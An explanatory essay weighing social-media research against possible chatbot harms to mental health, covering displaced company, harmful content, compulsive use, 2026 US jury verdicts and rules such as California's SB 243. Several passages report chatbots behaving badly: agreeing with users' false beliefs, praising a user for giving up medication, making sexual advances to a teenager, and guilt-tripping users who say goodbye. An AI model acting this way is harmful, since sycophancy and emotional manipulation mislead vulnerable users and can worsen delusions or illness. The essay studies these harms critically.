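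Social media probably has a small average effect on depression and a larger effect on some compulsive users. That average can't be applied to chatbots because it combines several possible causes, only some of which chatbots share.

### Lost sleep and lost company

The simplest explanation is that time on a feed replaces sleep and time with friends. Haidt and Rausch report that half of American teenage girls think social media hurts their sleep. They also describe a trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25. Those assigned to cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks slept better and became less depressed and anxious. People who gave up Facebook before the 2018 election also saw more of their family and friends.

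Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski point out that a study that measures only screen time can't show whether the harm came from the screen itself or from lost sleep and exercise. If a girl is miserable because TikTok keeps her up until two in the morning, her parents might help her as much by charging her phone in the kitchen overnight as by deleting the app.

Chatbots can displace other activities in the same way, and there is direct evidence that they can reduce time with other people. In the French trial, people told to have a personal conversation with AI every day ate dinner alone more often, and Americans who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people in person. Heavier users of Character.AI also reported spending less time with others. There is much less evidence about sleep, apart from individual accounts such as that of the man with five virtual lovers. Since most young people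 spend far less time with chatbots than on social media, they should also lose less sleep to chatbots on average.

A chatbot might displace company without taking up much time. A feed can replace a phone call to a sister only by filling the evening when the call would have happened, whereas a chatbot can remove the reason for the call. Someone who has just spent ten minutes telling a chatbot about an argument with her boss may feel no need to call anyone. If this is common, measuring time spent with a chatbot would underestimate how much company it displaces. Nobody seems to have tested this. Doing so would require asking people who they would otherwise have talked to, then checking whether they talked to them anyway.

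### Comparison with other people

Feeds show people a flattering selection of other people's lives and bodies. In an internal Meta survey of more than 50,000 Instagram users in ten countries, 37% of teenage girls often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies, compared with 26% of all users. Haidt and Rausch also describe a 2020 Meta experiment in which people who left Facebook for a week reported less social comparison, depression and loneliness. In the Hungarian survey, how often people compared themselves with others was one of the best predictors of addiction symptoms.

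Marano and colleagues cite a daily diary study that used phone records and found no consistent link between time on social media and dissatisfaction with one's body. This needn't contradict the Meta survey, since a girl might watch cookery videos for two hours without comparing herself with anyone, yet could feel worse about her body after five minutes of fitness influencers.

A private chat has no obvious counterpart to social comparison on a feed, since it doesn't show users their classmates, holiday photographs or counts of likes. The findings on comparison are therefore among the least useful for predicting how chatbots affect people, and Instagram's damage to girls' body image is a poor basis for predicting that chatbots will cause the same harm.

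Chatbots can prompt some weaker forms of comparison. A student might feel stupid when a chatbot writes a better essay in ten seconds, or a user might compare an impatient husband with a companion chatbot that never gets tired. Someone worried about her looks could also ask a chatbot to rate her photograph, but a feed can show her a more attractive stranger at any moment without her asking.

### Harmful content and hostile people

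People on all sides of the debate about depression can agree that some teenagers have terrible experiences on social media. Arturo Béjar, a former Instagram employee, led an internal survey of more than 200,000 users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 13% had seen violent or disturbing images and 28% had witnessed bullying. In 2022, an employee of Snap, which owns Snapchat, put user reports of sextortion (blackmail using sexual images) at around 10,000 a month and thought these were a small fraction of the abuse. Haidt and Rausch call these direct harms and know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer them every year.

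Hostile contact requires another person, and there isn't one in a private conversation with a chatbot. A chatbot doesn't introduce a 13-year-old to an adult stranger or pass her photograph around the school. This is chatbots' clearest advantage over social media, so the least disputed evidence of harm from social media is among the hardest to apply to chatbots.

The advantage isn't complete, because a chatbot can produce the same words as a hostile person. One teenager's Character.AI characters, for example, kept making sexual advances. A user can close such a conversation without fear of meeting the character at school, but the words may still be upsetting. People can also use other AI tools to make fake sexual images of a classmate, but that harm comes from classmates and strangers, often on social media, rather than from the victim's own use of a chatbot.

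Findings about harmful content apply more closely to chatbots. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* includes pornography and material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating among the risks of digital platforms, and a chatbot can write about any of these. A feed can show a girl a video about extreme dieting that she never searched for, while a chatbot usually writes about what the user has brought up. But unlike a video made for a mass audience, a chatbot can tailor its advice to her weight, her fears and what her parents have noticed.

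Other people are also less likely to notice a dangerous chatbot reply, because usually only the user sees it, while anyone who sees a dangerous post can report it. No published survey appears to have counted how many teenagers receive such replies in a typical week, as Béjar's did for Instagram. The evidence is limited to a handful of deaths and lawsuits, including the case of the 14-year-old Character.AI user, and laboratory examples such as the chatbot reply that praised a user for giving up medication. These show that serious failures happen but not how often.

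### Loss of control

Loss of control is the harm people most often have in mind when they compare chatbots with feeds. The American study of 11,000 adolescents is some of the better evidence for feeds, because it tracked compulsive use rather than hours of use. The closest study of chatbots followed Chinese adolescents for a semester and found that depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later depression. We therefore can't assume that the cycle found for feeds also exists for chatbots. This result doesn't show that chatbots are safer, because a semester may be too short for a cycle to appear and the two studies used different questionnaires.

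People also stay on feeds they would rather leave, in a way that they don't with private chatbots. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2023 study in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students on campus gave up the app too, students would on average have paid for it to happen. Many of them apparently used the apps because everyone else did.

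A person who deletes a companion app doesn't miss out on what friends are doing. If she keeps using it against her own wishes, the reason must be something else, such as habit, attachment or loneliness. General-purpose assistants are more like social media in this respect. A student who believes that the rest of the class writes essays with ChatGPT may feel unable to stop using it, even if he would prefer that everyone were banned from doing so.

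### Agreement with mistaken beliefs

A chatbot could cause harm in some ways that have no close parallel on a feed, so research on social media could miss them. The most worrying of these is steady agreement with a user's false beliefs.

Suppose a man has begun to suspect that his neighbours signal to each other about him with their porch lights. If he watches videos about surveillance, a feed might show him more of them. But those videos don't mention his neighbours, and some of the comments below them will probably be scathing. A chatbot can discuss his own street with him every night, help him keep a log of the lights and treat each new entry as significant. Unlike his friends, it wouldn't get worried or bored after a while.

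The tests of flattery and the British trial both found chatbots agreeing with users when they shouldn't, which is good evidence for the first step in this process. Evidence for the later steps is much weaker and comes largely from individual cases, in which it is hard to know whether the chatbot created a delusion, strengthened an existing one or became part of it, as radios and televisions did for earlier patients. A chatbot can also disagree with a user. If it gently told the man that neighbours turn on their lights for ordinary reasons, he might accept this more easily than if his brother said it.

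Chatbot users can also lose a companion when a company changes it, or lose skills by handing over work they used to do themselves. Neither harm has much to do with social media feeds, so a regulator who only checked which social media harms apply to chatbots would miss both.

### Research mistakes not to repeat

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, fear that researchers are about to repeat with AI the mistakes they made with social media. They examined 25 reviews of technology and young people's mental health, chosen from those that attracted the most attention. Eleven of the 12 systematic reviews assessed the quality of the studies they covered, but only four used those assessments when presenting their main findings. This omission matters because two of the reviews found that better studies tended to find smaller or more consistent effects.

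The first mistake they list is blaming one technology for a change that has many causes. If teenage depression rises in the same years as AI use, that alone won't show that AI caused it, because pandemics, poverty and other changes could affect both.

Another mistake is to measure use in hours. Mansfield and colleagues think this would work even worse for AI than it did for social media. An hour with a chatbot might be spent doing algebra or telling a fictional boyfriend about suicidal thoughts.

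They also criticise researchers for treating correlations as causes, ignoring how people were doing at the start, and mostly studying young people in rich countries. They want researchers to first ask young people how they use AI, then collect records of use, perhaps donated by users, and run randomised experiments where that is ethical.

Chatbot researchers have already made several of these mistakes. Most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed surveyed people only once, often students. Chatbot researchers have done better with experiments, running month-long randomised trials with hundreds or thousands of people within about three years of ChatGPT's release. But the large trials enrolled adults, so the evidence about children, the main concern of Mansfield and colleagues, still comes mostly from surveys and forum posts.

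Researchers also disagree about how long governments should wait for better evidence. Haidt and Rausch argue that wrongly restricting social media would do little harm, because children would only have to wait a few years for an account, while wrongly leaving it unrestricted could harm millions. Mansfield and colleagues answer that restrictions can do harm too. Social media has helped some gay and transgender teenagers, for example, and age limits can take attention away from the problem of harmful content. The same argument over chatbots will depend partly on how many isolated teenagers they really help, which nobody knows yet.

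### What the juries decided

American courts have been considering the same evidence. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley. She blamed social media for making her mental health worse and said her addiction to it had begun in childhood. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July.

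Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who welcomed both the result and a New Mexico verdict from the day before. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that penalty has no bearing on whether feeds damage mental health, because it followed a jury's finding that the company had misled Facebook users about privacy and hate speech.

A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims, ended without a verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube had settled with both teenagers earlier, and that Meta settled with the second teenager after jury selection had begun. Snap, the last company left, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). In August, Meta had also agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory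 and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Thousands of other cases are pending.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the science behind the verdicts is wrong, and Ferguson's *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026) says the juries' decisions aren't based on good science. But the Los Angeles jury had to decide whether two companies had been careless and whether this had harmed one woman, not what social media does to teenagers in general. A civil jury only has to find that such claims are more likely than not to be true.

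In the imaginary group of 1,000 teenagers, 10 of the 20 depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway, even if heavy use caused the whole difference in risk. Based on the statistics alone, each of the 20 would have only a 50% chance of having been harmed, so a jury would have to rely on what it learned about that person's life. A small average effect also can't show that the jury was wrong about Kaley, because something harmless to most people can seriously harm a few, as peanuts do. Settlements are even weaker evidence, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial whatever it believes about the science.

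The Los Angeles case may also be an awkward model for lawsuits over chatbots. American law protects platforms from liability for what other people post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own software, so the company would probably find that protection harder to claim. A plaintiff could sue over what the chatbot wrote, and might not need to prove addiction.

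### Rules made for feeds

Lawmakers and companies have applied some rules for feeds to chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in 2025, requires companion chatbots, at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, to remind users known to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. OpenAI added break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions the same year.

A reminder after three hours suits someone who scrolls all evening better than it suits most chatbot users. In the MIT Media Lab survey of companion app users, more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. The man with five virtual lovers spent about two hours a day with them, so he might never have seen a reminder. People attached to a chatbot also generally know it is an AI, so being told again may not change much.

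Limits on autoplay would change even less in a basic chatbot, which already waits for the user after every reply. The closest equivalents to autoplay are unprompted messages from companion apps and replies that discourage users from leaving.

Age limits are easier to apply to chatbots, and Character.AI has in effect adopted one for open-ended chats. Mansfield and colleagues are sceptical of both age and time limits. For ten years, South Korea barred children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m., and research suggested the law had no effect. Chatbots add another difficulty because teenagers can use the same assistant for chemistry homework and for company. A law covering only companion apps would not stop them from using a general assistant for company, but extending it to every chatbot would also block homework help.

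Rules about what a chatbot writes would fit the product better. A ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye, for instance, would be meaningless on TikTok, but De Freitas and colleagues found the practice in five of the six companion apps they tested.
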